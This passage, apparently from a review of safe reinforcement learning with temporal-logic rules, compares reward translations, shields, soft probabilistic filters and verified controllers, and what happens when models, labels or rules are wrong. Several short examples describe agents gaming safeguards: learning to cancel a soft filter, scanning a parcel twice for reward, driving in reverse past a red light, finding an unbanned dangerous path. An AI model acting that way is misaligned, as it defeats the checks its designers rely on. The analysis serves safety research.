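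Alur and colleagues show that averaging rewards over an endless run, instead of discounting them, works for simple rules. If the courier earns 1 at every step after delivery, its long-run average is 0.9 when it takes the ledge and 1 when it takes the road, which match its probabilities of success. But averaging fails for rules that require something to happen again and again.

### Rewards that ignore speed and frequency

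Hahn, Perez and colleagues (2018) explain in *Omega-Regular Objectives in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* why maximizing average reward can select the wrong policy. (Omega-regular rules are a class that includes every LTL rule.) Suppose one policy is certain to reach a marked transition every ten steps, while another has a 0.5 probability of reaching one at every step and a 0.5 probability of never reaching one. The first always satisfies the rule but earns only 0.1 per step, so maximizing the average selects the second, which earns 0.5 per step on average but fails half the time. An ordinary discount factor close to 1 leads to the same wrong choice.

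Hahn and colleagues wrote their paper to correct a method that Sadigh and colleagues had published in 2014. That method used a different type of automaton, a Rabin automaton, which has one or more pairs of "good" and "bad" transitions. The automaton accepts a run if, for at least one pair, the good transitions occur infinitely often and the bad ones only finitely often. Sadigh and colleagues rewarded the good transitions of a single pair and penalized its bad ones.

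In Hahn and colleagues' counterexample, an agent starts in one corner of a 2 × 2 grid, the opposite corner is forbidden, and the rule is to settle forever on either of the other two cells. The agent can rest or move, and a move takes it at random to one of the two neighbouring cells. Moving once and then resting always satisfies the rule. But each Rabin pair rewards settling on only one of the two cells, so an agent pursuing one pair's reward has a reason to move on if it lands on the other cell. If both directions are equally likely, that move ends in the forbidden corner half the time, and the agent's probability of success is only two thirds.

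A limit-deterministic Büchi automaton avoids this problem because it has a single set of marked transitions and the agent makes any guesses itself. But some automata with guesses don't work. For example, one that had to guess the next coin toss would reject half the runs, even for a rule that every run satisfies. *Good-for-MDPs Automata for Probabilistic Analysis and Reinforcement Learning* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2019) characterizes the automata that are safe to use as those for which, in every MDP, the best probability of acceptance in the product equals the best probability of satisfying the rule.

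To stop speed and frequency from affecting the reward, Hahn and colleagues add a new target state to the product. Each marked transition leads there with probability $1 - \zeta$, where $\zeta$ is a number between 0 and 1, and otherwise continues as before. The agent's aim is to reach the target. A run with infinitely many marked transitions gets there with probability 1, however far apart they are. A run with only $k$ of them gets there with probability

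$$1 - \zeta^k.$$

If the automaton takes a marked transition at every step after delivery, the ledge is worth 0.9 and the road 1 for every $\zeta$.

The remaining difficulty is that a run can collect some marked transitions and still break the rule. Suppose the rule is to keep making deliveries forever. The ledge always collapses after ten trips, so it satisfies the rule with probability 0. The road has a 20% chance of closing permanently and otherwise stays open forever, so it satisfies the rule with probability 0.8. With $\zeta = 0.8$, the ledge scores $1 - 0.8^{10} = 0.89$, higher than the road. With $\zeta = 0.9$, the ledge scores 0.65, lower than the road.

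Hahn and colleagues prove that every $\zeta$ above some threshold gives the right answer. Their proof shows that it is enough to have

$$(1 - \zeta)\, f < \delta,$$

where $f$ is the largest expected number of marked transitions before a run settles into its final pattern, and $\delta$ is the gap in success probability between the best policy and the next best. In the example, $f = 10$ and $\delta = 0.8$, so any $\zeta$ above 0.92 is safe. But both numbers depend on probabilities that the agent doesn't know. If some policy satisfies the rule with probability 1, every $\zeta$ works in theory.

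In practice, a low $\zeta$ can lead to a poor policy even then. In one of Hahn and colleagues' tests, the agent chose between a path full of marked transitions that ended in failure and a path that led to success. After 20,000 episodes with a low $\zeta$, Q-learning gave both paths the same value, and the resulting policy satisfied the rule only half the time. With a high enough $\zeta$, the policy always satisfied the rule.

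But a high $\zeta$ delays the reward, because the agent rarely reaches the target. *Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning with Omega-Regular Objectives* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2020) replaces the target with rewards of $1, \zeta, \zeta^2, \ldots$ for successive marked transitions, so discounting happens only when the agent earns a reward. The expected return is proportional to the probability of reaching the target in the earlier construction, so policies keep the same ranking.

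If waiting carries no penalty and the courier can stay at the start, waiting one more step has the same value as taking the road, because it can still take the road afterwards. A courier that always picks a highest-valued action might therefore wait forever. Hahn and colleagues' software avoids this by choosing at random among all the actions with the highest value, so the courier eventually sets off. Ordinary discounting makes waiting strictly worse, but it also makes the short, risky ledge more attractive.

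All these methods assume that the rule is the agent's only source of reward. If the courier also earns money for every day it stays at home, there may be no best policy. Waiting 100 days and then delivering satisfies the rule, but waiting 101 days earns more, and waiting forever breaks the rule.

### Why no fixed amount of training is enough

A designer can't use the theorems about optimal policies to decide when to stop training. The usual standard for deciding this is a "probably approximately correct" (PAC) guarantee. For any error $\varepsilon$ and failure probability $\delta$, the designer can calculate in advance a number of samples after which the learned policy is within $\varepsilon$ of the best with probability at least $1 - \delta$. That number may depend on how many states and actions there are, but not on the unknown transition probabilities. Algorithms with this guarantee exist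 for ordinary discounted rewards.

Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, prove that no such guarantee is possible for most LTL rules. In a version of their argument, the courier faces two unlabelled levers. Each pull of one lever opens the way to the customer with probability $p$, and each pull of the other sends the courier over a cliff with probability $p$. Otherwise nothing happens. A courier that always pulls the correct lever eventually succeeds with probability 1, and one that always pulls the wrong lever eventually crashes with probability 1.

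Until something happens, the levers look identical and the courier can only guess. After $N$ pulls, the probability that nothing has happened is $(1-p)^N$. Yang and colleagues derive from this that any algorithm needs at least

$$N \geq \frac{\log(2\delta)}{\log(1-p)}$$

samples. With $\delta = 0.1$, that is about 160 samples if $p$ is 0.01 and about 1.6 million if $p$ is one in a million. Since $p$ is unknown and can be arbitrarily small, no number chosen in advance is enough for every environment. This holds even for algorithms that can sample any state and action at will.

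The argument applies to "never crash" as well as to "eventually delivered". Alur and colleagues independently proved that no PAC algorithm exists for safety rules or for rules about reaching a goal. Yang and colleagues' theorem covers every LTL rule. They also tested several published algorithms, including one by Hahn and colleagues, and found that the number of samples needed for a 90% chance of a near-optimal policy rose steeply as $p$ fell.

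### Which rules escape, and what else can a designer do?

Yang and colleagues prove that an LTL rule allows a PAC guarantee exactly when it is "finitary", which means that you can always tell within some fixed number of steps whether a run satisfies it. "Delivered within 30 minutes" and "no crash in the next 1,000 steps" are finitary, but "never crash" is not, even though it is a safety property.

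A time limit helps because very rare events are unlikely to happen before it runs out. If each pull of the wrong lever has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a crash, the chance of a crash in 1,000 pulls is at most 0.1%, so a courier that can't tell the levers apart is still nearly optimal under the 1,000-step rule. Many real tasks end anyway, and for these a designer loses little by writing the time limit into the rule.

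For rules without a time limit, the designer can supply more information about the environment. If no possible event has a probability below 1%, a few hundred pulls will almost certainly reveal which lever is which. Yang and colleagues cite a 2014 algorithm that offers a PAC guarantee if the designer declares such a minimum probability. They also describe a 2019 method that trains for a set time and reports how close to optimal its policy is certain to be, although the reported error can be 1, in which case there is no useful guarantee.

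Another option is to replace the rule with a similar objective that is easier to learn. *Control Synthesis from Linear Temporal Logic Specifications using Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2019) uses an objective that discounts at every step by an amount that depends on the state. The resulting values approach the true probabilities of success as the discount factor approaches 1. Yang and colleagues conjectured that such objectives allow PAC guarantees as long as their parameters stay fixed. The conjecture can't hold for a method that discounts only after a reward, because the lever example rules out a PAC guarantee there in the same way.

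*Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* (2023) identifies a broad class of objectives that allow a guarantee. Roughly, a program must be able to compute how much of a run it must see to know the run's score to within any chosen error. Ordinary discounted rewards meet this condition because distant rewards add little to the score. But the guarantee applies to the substitute objective, which matches the original rule only in what the paper calls an "unreachable limit". With $\gamma = 0.9$, an algorithm could guarantee a near-optimal policy for the discounted courier, but that policy would take the ledge.

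### Before the policy is optimal

A policy can earn nearly the maximum reward while satisfying the rule much less often than it could. With $\gamma = 0.975$, just above the point where the road becomes the better choice, the road is worth 0.881 and the ledge 0.878. A courier that always takes the ledge gets within half a percent of the best return but crashes on one delivery in ten. Alur and colleagues prove that, for safety rules and rules about reaching a goal, no translation into discounted rewards of the general kind they study can ensure that a policy nearly optimal for the reward is also nearly optimal for the rule.

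The convergence results also apply only to environments with finitely many states, where the agent can store a value for every state and action. *Certified Reinforcement Learning with Logic Guidance* extends the method to continuous states with neural networks, but notes that designers who need convergence guarantees must use the finite version. Cloete and colleagues trained neural networks with rewards based on this type of automaton, but in one robot-arm task their agents failed in about a quarter of test episodes.

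None of this protects the agent during training. In Hasanbeig and colleagues' algorithm, an episode ends when the automaton reaches a state from which the rule can no longer be satisfied, and the agent starts again. Under "never crash", a crash ends the episode. The agent gets a reward of 0 for it, with no penalty, and learns to avoid crashes because safe runs earn more. If the courier splits its first 200 deliveries evenly between the two routes, it crashes about ten times. Once fully trained, the agent doesn't need a shield, which Hasanbeig and colleagues count as an advantage over the shields of Alshiekh and colleagues. It still needs the automaton, because its policy depends on the automaton's state.

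Constrained reinforcement learning, which includes Lagrangian methods, limits only the expected cost of violations, so it permits individual ones. If each crash has a cost of 1 and ends the delivery, a limit of 0.05 allows one delivery in twenty to end in a crash. If a run can contain many violations, it may be even harder to tell from the limit how often the agent breaks the rule. A car allowed to speed an average of once per trip could speed once on every trip, or a hundred times on one trip in a hundred.

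Many of these methods also discount the cost, so later violations count for less. With a discount factor of 0.99, a crash at step 300 adds only $0.99^{300} \approx 0.049$ to the discounted cost. A courier that is certain to crash at that step would therefore stay within a limit of 0.05. Only a limit of exactly 0 rules out every policy that might crash.

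## Can one method both filter actions and teach the agent?

One method can do both, but it usually makes safety less certain or adds training time. Probabilistic logic shields make risky actions less likely without ruling them out, and they let the agent learn through the filter. REVEL keeps a hard guarantee by pairing a neural network with a shield simple enough to verify, but verification usually takes most of the training time. *Automaton Constrained Q-Learning* learns the filter from experience, so the agent can break the rule until the filter is accurate.

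### Making risky actions less likely

Yang, Marra and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields*, start from a model that gives the probability $P(\text{safe} \mid s,a)$ that an action is safe in the present state. Their filter multiplies the agent's probability for each action by this number and rescales the results to add up to 1:

$$\pi^{+}(a \mid s) = \frac{P(\text{safe} \mid s,a)\,\pi(a \mid s)}{\sum_{a'} P(\text{safe} \mid s,a')\,\pi(a' \mid s)}.$$

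The model is a program in ProbLog, a language for rules with probabilities. Suppose a car's sensors report an obstacle ahead with probability 0.8, and accelerating towards an obstacle causes a crash 90% of the time. Accelerating is then safe with probability $1 - 0.8 \cdot 0.9 = 0.28$. The program uses only sensor readings and rules like this one, so the designer doesn't have to know the environment's full transition function.

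For the courier, the ledge is safe with probability 0.9 and the road with probability 1. If the courier starts out equally likely to take either route, the filter changes the ledge's probability to

$$\frac{0.9 \cdot 0.5}{0.9 \cdot 0.5 + 1 \cdot 0.5} \approx 0.47$$

and the road's to 0.53. Before any learning, the crash risk falls only from 5% to 4.7%.

Yang and colleagues prove that the filtered policy is at least as safe as the unfiltered one in every state. The improvement equals the variance of the actions' safety divided by their average safety. It is therefore zero if all actions are equally risky or if the agent has settled on one action, so a courier that always takes the ledge will keep taking it. Chatterji and Acar (2024) state in *Analyzing Probabilistic Logic Shields for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that the method raises expected safety but doesn't guarantee that each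 step is safe. A soft filter of this kind is guidance, although it is called a shield, because a forbidden action can still reach the environment.

*Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning* (Debot, Venturato and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from MiniHack, a toolkit for building small dungeon games. In the example, the probability of lava is 0.9 to the agent's right and 0.1 to its left.

| Move | Probability before the filter | Probability of safety | Probability after the filter |
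|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 0.10 | 0.9 | 0.25 |
| Right | 0.70 | 0.1 | 0.19 |
| Up | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Down | 0.20 | 1 | 0.56 |

The chance of stepping into lava falls from 64% to 20%, a large improvement but still not safe. The sensors in Debot and colleagues' games are perfect. If each move also has only one possible outcome, every action is either definitely safe or definitely unsafe, and the filter becomes an ordinary mask. A user can then add lava or change the rule after training, and the agent stays safe without retraining. The agent has no such guarantee in the game with a slippery floor, because even a careful move may end in lava.

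A filter can change the probabilities of actions and still enforce a limit on expected risk. *ProSh* adjusts the agent's whole distribution over actions before sampling so that the expected risk stays within a budget, though errors in its learned risk estimate can push the risk over that budget.

### Learning through the filter

The filter's formula is differentiable, so a policy gradient algorithm such as PPO can adjust the network according to the filtered probabilities. Yang and colleagues also add a safety loss, $-\log P_{\pi^+}(\text{safe} \mid s)$, which is zero if the filtered policy is certain to act safely. The network's parameters then move in the direction

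$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \Psi_t\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi^{+}_\theta(a_t \mid s_t) + \alpha\, \nabla_\theta \log P_{\pi^+_\theta}(\text{safe} \mid s_t)\Big],$$

where $\Psi_t$ is an estimate of the return and $\alpha$ sets the weight of the safety loss. (The published formula has a minus sign before $\alpha$, which would make the policy less safe and is probably a misprint.)

Without the safety loss, the agent can learn to cancel the filter. Multiplying the ledge's probability by 0.9 is equivalent to lowering its logit by about 0.105, so the network can restore the old probabilities by raising that logit by the same amount. The courier has a reason to do this because the ledge earns more. If it instead maximizes its average reward minus $\alpha$ times the safety loss, it always takes the ledge when $\alpha$ is below 9 and always takes the road when $\alpha$ is above 10. In between it mixes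 the two, with an even split at 9.5. The designer therefore still has to choose $\alpha$ to suit the environment, much as with a fixed penalty for each crash.

Yang and colleagues saw this effect in *Stars*, a grid game in which the agent collects stars and must avoid fires. In the easier version with noisy sensors, an agent without the safety loss had a return of 0.95 and a violation score of 0.29, both on scales from 0 to 1. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the return fell to 0.68 and the violation score to 0.01. Raising $\alpha$ to 5 made both worse, with a return of 0.17 and a violation score of 0.50.

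They also state that the method converges to an optimal policy if the agent has perfect safety information in all states. As with correct masking, the argument is that the gradient is then correct for the policy the agent actually follows. But for a neural network, a correct gradient leads at best to a local optimum, so the claim is somewhat too strong.

The agent can learn about danger from this safety loss only while the filter still lets some unsafe actions through, so it also learns nothing from the loss when the filter has perfect information. If every action is either certainly safe or certainly unsafe, the filtered policy is always safe and its safety loss is always zero. Blocked actions then get no gradient, as with any correct mask.

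A designer could avoid this by applying the loss to the unfiltered policy instead. With equal logits, each update would then raise the road's logit and lower the ledge's, while the mask kept the courier on the road. This resembles punishing blocked proposals, but it also covers dangerous actions that the agent didn't propose.

### How soft filters perform

Yang and colleagues compared their method with plain PPO and with a hard shield that rejects actions until the agent picks a safe one. Besides *Stars*, they used a version of *Pac-Man* with moving ghosts and a car-racing game in which the car must stay off the grass. Each agent trained for 600,000 steps with five random seeds. The table shows violation scores with sensors more than 99% accurate. The hard shield had to round the sensor readings to 0 or 1.

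| Task | No shield | Hard shield | Soft filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Stars*, easier | 0.90 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| *Stars*, harder | 0.89 | 0.59 | 0.35 |
| *Pac-Man*, one ghost | 0.92 | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| *Pac-Man*, two ghosts | 0.82 | 0.67 | 0.59 |
| Car racing, smoother track | 0.60 | 0.82 | 0.18 |
| Car racing, curlier track | 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.17 |

The soft filter's average return was also slightly higher, at 0.68, against 0.62 for the hard shield and 0.64 for plain PPO. On the smoother racing track, the hard shield did worse than no shield. Better sensors didn't help, and the hard shield scored 0.84 there even with perfect ones. The sensors detect nearby grass but not the car's speed, so an action that looks safe may still carry the car off the track. A shield computed from a model that includes speed would probably have done much better, but Yang and colleagues left out methods that need a full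 model.

The soft filter also misses later violations if its rules cover only the next step. In *Pac-Man*, looking two steps ahead instead of one lowered the violation score from 0.82 to 0.65, and a third step lowered it to 0.57. But the compiled program grew from 116 elements for one step to 8,246 for three and 373,676 for four. Evaluating the four-step version took 27 seconds, too long for training.

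*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues, 2026) extends the filter to account for safety over several steps without a larger program. The agent chooses among "options", behaviours that last several steps, such as driving to the next intersection. An option's safety is the expected product of the safety of its steps. If an option crosses a harmless bridge and then takes the ledge, its safety is $1 \cdot 0.9 = 0.9$, whereas a one-step filter would give crossing the bridge a safety of 1. The agent learns these values from experience, much as Q-learning learns returns, and the filter then multiplies each option's probability by its estimated safety.

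Ascari and colleagues tested this in a simulated city with pedestrians to avoid. On one map, where the agent had a 30% chance at each step of repeating its last move, the new method led to 75% fewer violations than the one-step filter when it learned its safety estimates during training, and 98% fewer when it learned them beforehand. The 75% figure is fairer, because learning the estimates beforehand also takes experience. On a larger map, the agent with the one-step filter committed few violations but never learned to reach its goal. The guarantee is no stronger than before, because the new method only makes risky actions less likely, and now the safety estimates may also be wrong.

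### Filters for several agents

Chatterji and Acar give each agent in a group its own soft filter. They also adapt the method to Q-learning by adding the safety loss to the usual prediction error. In their stag hunt game, two players each earn 4 if both hunt a stag. Hunting a hare earns 2 whatever the other player does, and hunting a stag alone brings a penalty. The agents settled on hares and earned 1.99 on average without a filter, but earned 4.00 with one that ruled out hares.

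In a grid-world version of the stag hunt, a weak filter required cooperation only when both agents were near a stag, and a strong one encouraged it everywhere. The average return per episode was 16 without a filter, 80 with the weak one and 393 with the strong one. These filters contain the solution to the game, so the results mainly show that a designer who knows the better outcome can lead the agents to it.

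When only some of five agents had a filter, cooperation still increased with the number of filtered agents, and it generally increased most when all five agents shared one network. Chatterji and Acar attribute this to the safety signal that filtered agents pass to the shared network. But in one of these experiments the filter allowed only one action, and by the formula above such a filter gives the policy no gradient. The effect may therefore depend on an implementation detail, such as which policy the safety loss applies to.

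### A verified shield that improves during training

Anderson, Verma and colleagues (2020), in *Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning with Formally Verified Exploration*, keep the hard guarantee. Their method, REVEL, combines a neural network $f$ with a simple controller $g$, which acts as the shield:

$$h(s) = \begin{cases} f(s) & \text{if } P^{\#}(s,f(s)) \subseteq \phi \\ g(s) & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

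Here $P^{\#}(s,a)$ contains every state that could follow action $a$. The set $\phi$ contains all the starting states and no unsafe ones, and a verifier has proved that $g$ never takes the agent out of it. If the network's action is certain to keep the agent in $\phi$, the agent takes it. Otherwise it follows $g$. The agent is therefore safe however badly the network behaves.

Training starts with a safe controller that the designer has built by hand, and then repeats three steps:

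1. The network learns to imitate the current controller.
2. An ordinary policy gradient algorithm improves the network while the controller and $\phi$ stay fixed.
3. The program searches for a new controller that behaves as much like the improved policy as possible, and verifies it.

Imitating a safe policy doesn't guarantee safety, because the copy may differ from the original in the states that matter. *An Inductive Synthesis Framework for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning* (2019) makes this point about a program derived from a neural network. A proof that the program is safe doesn't cover the network, so the method keeps the program running as a shield.

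In REVEL, copying errors can reduce performance but not safety. When the network copies the controller badly, the check in $h$ catches its unsafe actions. When the new controller copies the improved policy, every learning step ends with a controller that the verifier has proved safe. But this guarantee covers only the combined policy, not the network used alone after training.

Verification is practical because the controllers are piecewise linear, which means they apply a linear formula in each region of the state space. Anderson and colleagues report that the best tools couldn't verify even one of their neural networks within half an hour.

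They also prove a regret bound, which compares the average cost $J$ of the controllers $g_1, \ldots, g_T$ with that of the best controller $g^*$ of this simple kind:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T} J(g_i)\Big] - J(g^*) = O\Big(\sigma\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{T} + \epsilon} + \beta + L_J\,\zeta\Big).$$

The terms $\sigma$ and $\beta$ measure the noise and bias in the gradient estimates, $\epsilon$ is the error in copying the policy, and $L_J$ describes how smoothly the cost changes. The probability that the shield takes over is at most $\zeta$. When it does, the network's output has no effect, so the update contains no useful information about that output. More training shrinks only the $1/T$ part. The proof also assumes that the cost is a convex function of the policy, which is unlikely in realistic control problems, but the safety guarantee doesn't depend on this assumption.

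Anderson and colleagues compared REVEL with CPO and with DDPG, a standard algorithm for continuous actions, on ten control tasks. CPO and DDPG each violated safety in eight of the tasks, in some cases thousands of times per run. REVEL performed as well as DDPG or better in seven. Updating the shield helped in four tasks, where REVEL did better than a version with a fixed shield. In a task where a car follows another as closely as it safely can, the agent with the fixed shield slowed down early, while REVEL's agent closed the gap faster and braked later without crashing.

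Early in training, the shield took over in as many as 20% of steps. By the end, it no longer intervened in several tasks, so the network had learned to stay within the limits. The courier could learn this too, but no new controller would let it take the ledge, because the worst case there is a crash. Updating the shield helps only if the first one was stricter than the rule requires.

In eight of the ten tasks, computing shields took 87% of the training time on average. In the slowest task, it took nearly eight hours, compared with a little over an hour for the network. The designer also has to write a correct worst-case model by hand. *Guiding Safe Exploration with Weakest Preconditions* (2022) replaces that model with one that the agent learns and keeps updating. This led to far fewer violations on average than purely neural methods, but an error in the learned model can let an unsafe action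 through.

### Learning the filter along with the task

*Automaton Constrained Q-Learning* requires no model of the environment. It translates an LTL rule into an automaton and reads two things from each automaton state: what the agent must avoid there, and which subgoals would move the task forward. What the agent must avoid can therefore change as the task progresses. The agent learns a value for progress, $Q^r$, and one for safety, $Q^c$, and then chooses

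$$\pi(s) = \arg\max_{a \,:\, Q^c(s,a) > L} Q^r(s,a).$$

The safety value filters the actions, and the agent takes the most rewarding one that remains. If the agent misses its subgoal, the algorithm still trains on the attempt by relabeling it as a successful trip to the place the agent reached.

The safety value is the expected minimum of a safety score over the rest of the run. The score is negative whenever the agent breaks the rule, so a single violation makes the minimum negative. A sum of costs would be harder to learn, because it also depends on how many violations there are and when they happen.

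With random outcomes, however, an action's average score can be high even if the action sometimes causes a violation. Suppose the score is 1 for a safe delivery and −1 for a crash. The ledge's safety value is then $0.9 \cdot 1 + 0.1 \cdot (-1) = 0.8$, well above the paper's usual limit of $L = 0$, so the courier may take it. To rule out the ledge, the designer would have to raise $L$ to at least 0.8.

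The paper proves that both values converge to the correct ones if there are finitely many states and actions and the step sizes shrink at suitable rates. Until they converge, the filter may be wrong, so there is no guarantee during training. The experiments used neural networks and continuous states, which the proof doesn't cover.

Even so, the method did much better than both a reward machine with shaping and a hierarchical method that penalized violations. In one task, a simulated robot had to reach a goal without entering a forbidden region. The method succeeded in 100% of test episodes with a point mass, 95% with a quadcopter and 85% with a four-legged robot. Neither of the other methods exceeded 15% with any robot. When the forbidden region disappeared partway through the task, the method succeeded in only 60% of episodes with the point mass, and results varied greatly between training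 runs.

Both main ideas contributed to these results. Average success on all tasks except the endless one fell from 91.5% to 12.9% without relabelling. Success on the tasks with safety rules fell from 75.4% to 4.6% when a sum of costs replaced the minimum. A policy trained in simulation also worked on a real robot arm in a storage cabinet.

### The same rule in three places

*Managing Action Preconditions in Neuro-Symbolic RL* (Oswald, Deuser and Bräunl, 2026) compares filtering and teaching by using the same rules in three ways. The rules state when an action is possible, for example that an agent can pick up a key only if its hands are free. One version filters actions only after training, another also filters them during training, and the third trains part of the network to predict which actions the rules allow. The filters also carry out some permitted actions automatically instead of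 leaving them to the agent.

In a maze with a locked door and a hidden key, an agent with plain training succeeded in 88.8% of episodes. Filtering its actions only after training raised this to 90.0%, teaching the rules to the network raised it to 93.8%, and filtering throughout raised it to 98.2%. Only the last improvement is clearly larger than the variation between runs. In a task where a robot arm picks up a block, all versions reached about 97%, but the version with filtering throughout and the version taught the rules each got there in less than half the time.

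Only the versions with an external filter guarantee that the agent never attempts a forbidden action. The network that learned the rules can still get them wrong. Oswald and colleagues didn't test a version that learns the rules and also keeps the filter.

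## What happens when the model, the labels or the rule is wrong?

A shield's guarantee depends on its model of the environment, the labels that record which facts are true, and the rule. If the model or the labels are wrong, the shield may allow a dangerous action, and if the rule is wrong, the shield will enforce it anyway. A guided agent learns from what happens in the environment, so it can often make up for a wrong model, but it may be rewarded for the wrong thing if the labels are wrong. Some newer shields learn their models from data, which is difficult because an agent gets data about danger by taking dangerous actions.

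### When the model is wrong

The shield for the hot-water tank lets the agent open the valve at a level of 93 because its model limits the inflow to 2 litres a second. Suppose the real inflow can reach 2.5 litres a second. Once open, the valve has to stay open for three seconds, so the level can rise to 95.5, 98 and then 100.5, which overflows the tank. The proof of safety doesn't apply to this tank because the inflow can exceed the model's limit.

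An unexpected event can also end the protection permanently. In Alshiekh and colleagues' game, such an event leads to the "paradise state", where every action counts as safe. After the first second with an inflow of 2.5 litres, the shield would therefore allow any action. A designer who uses this construction should at least have the system raise an alarm when that happens.

A wrong model can even make a shielded agent less safe than an unshielded one. Suppose a landslide damages the road, so that 20% of trips along it now end in a crash without pay. The shield's model doesn't include the landslide, so the shield still blocks the ledge, where only 10% of trips end in a crash, and sends the courier along the road. For a guided courier with a penalty of 15 per crash, the ledge is now worth $9 - 1.5 = 7.5$ on average and the road $6.4 - 3 = 3.4$. If the courier is still learning, it will eventually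 switch to the ledge and halve its crash rate. But if it learned in a simulator without the landslide, its estimates would be wrong in the same way as the shield's model.

A shield can also be wrong about risk when its model has correct probabilities, if it doesn't look far enough ahead. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* compares lookaheads in five environments. The choice of lookahead mattered most in the environment with the gravity well and in one where the agent chooses between a safe road and a more rewarding but risky one, then follows that road for 100 steps.

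| Steps the shield looks ahead | Reward, gravity | Unsafe episodes, gravity | Reward, crossroads | Unsafe episodes, crossroads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 24.61 | 47.1% | 9.57 | 40.1% |
| 50 | 19.36 | 13.2% | 9.57 | 40.1% |
| 100 | 8.27 | 4.0% | 5.12 | 0.0% |
| 200 | 1.24 | 1.5% | 5.12 | 0.0% |

At the crossroads, the shield did not change the agent's choice until the shield's lookahead covered the whole road. Near the gravity well, each increase in lookahead made the agent safer but reduced its reward.

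### When the labels are wrong

To apply a rule about crashes or red lights, a system has to decide when a crash has happened or a light is red. This is the job of the labelling function, which in practice is often a sensor or an image classifier. Parac, Nodari and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments*, show how misleading even a good sensor can be. Their robot has to fetch coffee in an office of 108 grid cells, two of which have a coffee machine. The sensor is right 99% of the time, whether or not there is a machine. If the robot is equally likely to be in any cell, the probability that a detection is correct is only

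$$\frac{0.99 \cdot 2}{0.99 \cdot 2 + 0.01 \cdot 106} \approx 0.65,$$

because the 106 other cells produce so many false alarms. A robot that treats every detection as certain would go to the office without coffee about a third of the time.

Parac and colleagues' method tracks the probability of each state of the reward machine and gives these probabilities to the agent's network. It also learns the reward machine from the noisy data. At each step, the agent's reward is the rise in the probability that it has completed the task, minus the rise in the probability that it has failed. A false detection can therefore earn reward, though the method assumes that the agent learns for certain when an episode ends and whether it succeeded.

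In the coffee task, agents with this method succeeded consistently even when only 80% of the noisy sensor's detections were correct. An earlier method that ignores noise did well with perfect sensors but much worse with noisy ones. With 80% correct detections, agents using the new method learned to visit up to three places in order, but did somewhat worse with four and much worse with five, because the chance of a run without sensor errors falls exponentially as the task gets longer.

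In another test, all the sensors relevant to the coffee task were noisy, and the learned machine did better than a correct one written by hand. With the handwritten machine, the agent's belief that it had finished grew a little with each step, which could end the episode too early. So a correct rule isn't necessarily the best one when the labels are faulty.

Sensor errors are especially harmful when they repeat. Li, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments*, describe a robot that has to dig up gold and take it to a depot but can't reliably tell gold from worthless pyrite. Suppose it believes that a certain cell has gold with probability 0.3. If it treats each dig there as independent evidence, its belief that it has found gold after $k$ digs is

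$$1 - 0.7^k,$$

which is 0.51 after two digs and 0.97 after ten. In reality the cell either has gold or doesn't, so the probability stays at 0.3. Agents that updated their beliefs this way kept digging in the same cell. Agents that rounded each probability to yes or no often dug up pyrite in a cell they rated at 0.6, then went straight to the depot.

In a driving task, the agent had to fetch a package without running a red light, and its only camera faced forward. The agents that rounded often drove through the intersection in reverse, so they couldn't see the light. They did this even though Li and colleagues gave them the true rewards during training, including a delayed penalty for running the light, and the wrong labels affected only what they believed about their progress.

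Li and colleagues address this by training a network to predict the reward machine's state from the agent's whole history, so that it can learn which errors occur together. Agents with this network did about as well as agents with perfect labels. But the network needs examples with the correct machine states (2,000 episodes for each of the larger tasks), and Li and colleagues warn that some transitions may be too rare to learn from. In a safety rule, those may well be the violations.

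A shield that relies on the same labels has no reward signal to reveal its mistakes. Suppose a courier always proposes taking the ledge, and its shield uses a camera that misses 1% of ledges. If the errors are independent from one delivery to the next, the courier takes the ledge about ten times in 1,000 deliveries and crashes about once. If the camera always misses this particular ledge, the courier takes it every time and crashes about 100 times. The camera's average error rate over all ledges could be 1% in both cases.

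False alarms matter too. If one path in a hundred is a ledge and the camera is right 99% of the time, half of its warnings are false, so the shield blocks as many safe paths as ledges. A soft filter could use the 0.5 probability that a flagged path is a ledge, but a hard shield has to either block the path or allow it.

### When the rule is wrong

It is easy to write a rule that means something different from what the designer intended. Goodall and Belardinelli trained agents to play *Seaquest* with a rule that, by their description, lets the submarine surface only when it carries a diver. Part of their formula reads

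$$\mathbf{G}\big((\mathit{surface} \wedge \mathbf{X}\,\neg\mathit{surface}) \rightarrow \mathbf{G}(\mathit{surface} \rightarrow \mathit{diver})\big).$$

"Always" includes the present moment, when the submarine is still at the surface, so the formula as printed requires a diver on board before the first dive. An exact shield would therefore never let the submarine leave the surface. Adding an $\mathbf{X}$ before the second $\mathbf{G}$ would fix this. The error is probably only in the published formula, since the agents scored well with few violations.

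The corrected rule also forbids running out of oxygen, so a submarine that is low on oxygen and has no diver will break the rule whether it surfaces or not. A shield has to keep the agent from entering such situations, which may leave the agent with few options or none.

A shield doesn't protect against dangers that its rule leaves out. For example, Politowicz and colleagues' rule for balancing a pole didn't mention the position of the cart, and their shielded agents did poorly. Learning can make such an omission worse. If the rule bans the ledge but not an equally dangerous path beside it that gives as much reward, a courier that maximizes its reward will find that path.

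A guided agent can override a rule that is too strict, but only if the extra reward for breaking it outweighs the penalty. Suppose a new tunnel is safe and gives a reward of 15, but an outdated rule forbids it. A shielded courier never uses the tunnel. A guided courier with a penalty of 3 per violation does, because $15 - 3 = 12$ is more than the road's reward of 8. With a penalty of 10, it would stay on the road. The guided courier would make the same calculation if the tunnel were dangerous and the rule correct, so the same weakness that helps here also lets guided agents break good rules.

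An agent can also exploit a reward for following a rule. If the courier gets a reward whenever a scanner registers a delivery, it may learn to scan the same parcel twice. A shield doesn't create this incentive because it gives no reward.

### Allowing for uncertain probabilities

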